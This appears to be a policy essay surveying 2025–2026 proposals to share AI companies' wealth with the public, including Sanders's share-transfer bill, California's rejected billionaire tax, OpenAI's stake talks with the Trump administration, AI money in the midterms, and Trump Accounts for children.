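A public fund would hold the shares. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, would vote the shares and choose directors. Their goals would include worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, and the directors could pursue these goals even if this reduced profit. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders wants the public to be able "to stand up and say no" to harmful AI developments.

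Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Its $7 trillion would be only about 4% of American household wealth, so the transfer would not yet be a socialist policy.

The public would be more certain to get the shares than the payments. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or about $350 billion, but it would have to approve the money, as Alaska's legislature does with the state's dividend. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends. For the public's half to bring in $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in total dividends, roughly what all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2025. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet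 profitable.

The bill could also discourage investment, because the tax would apply again whenever a company issued new shares. The company would have to give the Treasury the same number free. If a company sold $100 million of new shares to build a data centre, the Treasury would receive another $100 million of shares at the expense of the existing shareholders. They would break even only if the data centre added at least $200 million to the company's value. A company could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting its profits, but AI companies without profits rely heavily on selling shares.

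Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to handicap American companies and push them offshore. Sanders anticipated part of this problem. The bill would generally still treat an American AI business as American after a foreign takeover if the old shareholders held most of the new company, or if it was still run from the United States and did much of its business there. But these rules would do little to stop investors from starting the next AI company abroad.

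Other critics worry about the government's role as an owner. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues that putting representatives with the same goals on every AI company's board would weaken competition, even though the bill bars the commission from coordinating rivals. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who doubts that the government can regulate companies neutrally when it owns part of them. Corporation tax already gives the government an interest in companies' profits, but owning half of their shares would give it a much larger one.

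Although 69% of Americans supported the idea in a poll that did not name Sanders, the bill has made no progress in Congress. In August it still had one sponsor and was before the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders would have to introduce it again.

### California's billionaire tax

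California's voters rejected a much milder measure. In October 2025 SEIU-UHW, a health workers' union, proposed a one-time 5% tax on Californians worth more than $1 billion. It would have covered most of their wealth, including their stakes in companies, according to Kaplow (2026), in *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion, mostly to make up for federal cuts to health care. If wealth earns 5% a year, the tax would have taken about one year's return.

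The tax would have applied to billionaires living in California on 1 January 2026, so they could not escape it by leaving during the campaign. In December 2025, shortly before the cutoff, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, moved several business entities out of the state, and the investor Peter Thiel opened an office in Miami. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he was fine with paying the tax.

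Research from Scandinavia suggests that few rich people leave because of a wealth tax, but in California even a few departures could greatly reduce revenue. Page was worth roughly $250 billion, so if he had successfully given up his Californian residence, the state would have lost about $12 billion, or an eighth of the wealth tax's expected revenue. The state Legislative Analyst's Office also warned that departures could reduce income tax revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more.

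The union collected enough signatures to put the tax on the November 2026 ballot as Proposition 40. Billionaires spent $378 million against it, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*. With $100 billion at stake, that spending made financial sense if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by just 0.4 percentage points.

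Some on the left joined the billionaires in opposing the tax, including Democratic Governor Gavin Newsom, the California Teachers Association and the state's Planned Parenthood organisation. They argued that a one-time tax would not solve the state's financial problems. Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2%.

Owners also won protection against future taxes. Tech billionaires had put a rival measure on the ballot, Proposition 42, which prohibits new taxes on business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires spent $159 million on it, while firefighters' and police unions promoted it as a way to protect pensions and retirement accounts. The measure passed (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026). SEIU-UHW plans to try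 again in 2028, but it would probably have to persuade voters to lift the ban as well as approve a tax.

However, Californians approved a tax on high incomes on the same ballot, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026). They may prefer taxes on income to taxes on wealth, or the campaign may have turned them against Proposition 40. The proposition would have funded public services rather than payments to voters, so the vote did not test support for a dividend.

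### What AI companies and investors have proposed

Some AI companies began proposing to share their gains before Sanders introduced his bill. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed in *Moore's Law for Everything* that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value into a fund every year, in shares. A similar tax on land would add to the fund, and every adult would receive cash and shares from it. If people kept their shares, the public would own half of these companies after about 28 years. Altman's plan would take longer than Sanders's transfer but would cover large companies in every industry, so it could eventually meet the definition of a socialist policy.

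OpenAI's more recent proposals are less specific. In April 2026 the company suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", but did not say that companies should hand over half their shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had already been privately suggesting a government stake to officials. In July, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that the company was in early talks about handing over 5%.

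OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June, so a 5% stake would have been worth about $43 billion, or $125 per American. If the government paid out 5% of the stake's value each year, each person would get about $6. If every company in Sanders's plan gave up 5%, the payment would be about $100.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a June essay that many people would probably need long-term income support if AI permanently lowered the demand for labour on a large scale. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund a basic income, he wrote, and universal capital accounts would be another option. Anthropic has also said it is exploring a "digital dividend", according to The Financial Express. Sanders's bill cites Anthropic as a supporter of sovereign wealth funds, but in October 2025 the company listed them among several ideas worth studying and did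 not endorse them.

These statements are evidence that some owners accept the principle of sharing, although such statements are easy to make. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) connects the talks with scrutiny in Washington over whether Americans would benefit from AI companies' valuations. OpenAI may therefore have been offering a small stake partly to avoid losing a large one. But Altman proposed a much larger transfer in 2021, when there was little political pressure to do so.

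Other owners reject the premise that people will need a share. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that higher productivity lowers prices and creates demand for new kinds of work. On this view, owners make the most money by selling AI cheaply to as many people as possible, so most of the benefit goes to users. Andreessen also thinks the greatest danger is that China overtakes the United States. He wrote in a later manifesto that a basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". Cheap AI services benefit people who have other income, but they would not replace lost wages.

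The more general argument about growth is harder to dismiss. Amodei expects fast growth to provide the tax base for shared prosperity, and a high tax now could leave less to share later. If investment moved to China, American voters would also lose the chance to tax it. But voters would have to wait for their share, and they may have less power to claim it once the economy no longer needs their work.

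### The Trump administration

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a plan for a United States sovereign wealth fund, without linking it to AI. That June David Sacks, his adviser on AI, said the idea that people would live on government payments instead of working was a fantasy of the left. By June 2026 Sacks had left the job and Trump was talking about giving the public a share of AI companies, which he said would be like a partnership with the American people (Axios' *Trump* (2026)).

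Trump said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on some economic questions. But Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that Trump was discussing voluntary stakes, while Sanders wanted a compulsory tax. The stakes Trump discussed were also much smaller, mostly between 1% and 5%.

Trump told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*, that he expected the companies to agree because the plan would make AI popular. Elites in Acemoglu and colleagues' model similarly share income to prevent revolution, though the AI companies risked unpopularity and regulation instead. If popularity is the companies' reason for sharing, they will have little reason to share more than it takes to calm the public.

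*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government already owned parts of Intel and IBM but had no legal mechanism for passing AI shares on to citizens. DeHaven points out that an executive order cannot create a wealth fund. Unless Congress passes a law, any stake would therefore belong to the government, and citizens would have no personal right to a payment.

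### Mamdani, the midterms and AI money

Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, won New York's mayoral election in November 2025, but there is little reason to think AI had much to do with it. He campaigned on the cost of living, promising a rent freeze, free buses and free childcare, with higher taxes on companies and on incomes above $1 million. Young voters strongly supported him. Some of them were struggling to find a first job, and AI may have made that slightly harder, but high rents are a more obvious explanation for their support.

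Thiel, who is not a socialist, argued that young people like these may turn against capitalism if student debt and unaffordable homes leave them with no stake in it. If he is right, full automation could have the same effect on people of all ages.

AI more clearly influenced other elections that day, mainly through the data centres it needs. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) describes data centres as a possible factor in Democratic victories in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia, where rising electricity bills were a major issue. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that opposition to data centres helped decide some important races. These results are weak evidence that voters want to share AI wealth, because people can oppose a data centre over its noise or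 their electricity bills without wanting to own part of it.

AI companies and investors spent heavily on these elections, mainly to influence regulation. The largest group, Leading the Future, wanted a single national law that would override state rules on AI. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to NOTUS. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the group $12.5 million each. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for stronger safety rules.

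By the end of June, the two largest groups had raised more than $200 million and spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional candidates, according to CNBC (2026). The full amount is hard to establish because Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors, as Citation Needed points out. Voters often could not tell what the money was for. NBC News found that the groups' first advertisements used issues such as immigration and did not mention AI.

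The spending seems to have achieved little. In June, Fortune reported that AI companies had got "very little in return" from 35 elections. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost a congressional primary in which both sides spent money. Doug Fiefia, a Republican the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won a race for the Utah state senate (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)).

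Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI groups lost in November, as did the groups' biggest general election bet, in South Carolina. But Republicans did badly overall, so voters may not have been reacting to AI money.

Owners had more success in California, perhaps because they greatly outspent the other side and voters had no candidate or party label to guide them on the measure. In the congressional races, AI companies funded both sides. Owners could therefore probably achieve more than the midterms suggest if they united against a tax on AI wealth.

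### Proposals outside the United States

South Korea has gone further than most countries in putting public money into AI. In March 2025 Lee Jae-myung, then the opposition leader, imagined a Korean company as successful as Nvidia in which the public owned 30%. He suggested that people might then depend less on taxes. Conservatives attacked the idea as socialist, but Lee won the presidency three months later.

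The policy that followed was more modest. In December 2025 the government launched a fund of 150 trillion won (about $100 billion) to invest in AI, chips and other industries over five years. About half the money was to come from private investors. The plan reserved roughly 2% of the fund for ordinary savers, with the government absorbing part of any losses. This may help people with savings to invest, but it does not give every citizen a share.

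Britain has not introduced a basic income. In January 2026 Jason Stockwood, then the investment minister, said that people in government were talking about some form of basic income for workers whose industries AI disrupts, but it was not government policy.

Most countries have no leading AI company of their own, so they would have to tax American ones. Canada planned a similar tax, a 3% levy on large technology companies' revenue from online services. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada dropped the tax just before the first payments were due. A majority in a smaller country could therefore vote for a tax on AI companies and still not collect it, because the United States can threaten that country's exports.

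### What has become law

The largest proposals have made the least progress.

| Measure | Size | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's share transfer | About $7 trillion | Bill with no committee vote |
| Government stake in OpenAI | About $43 billion | Early talks reported in July |
| California's billionaire tax | About $100 billion, once | Rejected by voters |
| California's ban on new wealth taxes | No direct payment | Approved by voters |
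| South Korea's investment fund | About $100 billion over five years | In operation, with a small part for savers |
| American children's accounts | About $3.6 billion a year | Law since July 2025 |

The children's accounts, known as Trump Accounts, are the closest thing in American law to universal basic capital. The government deposits $1,000 for every citizen born from 2025 to 2028 and invests it in American shares, including those of the large technology companies. The child generally cannot withdraw the money before turning 18. If shares return 5% a year after inflation, the deposit will be worth about $2,400 in today's money by then.

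A Republican Congress passed the accounts as part of a tax law and did not present them as a response to AI. The accounts show that politicians who reject socialism may still support giving people capital, at least when no particular group of owners must give up shares. But families can add up to $5,000 a year, so children from richer families could end up with far more. At the same return, a child whose family added the full amount every year would have about $140,000 more at 18 than one who received only the government's deposit.
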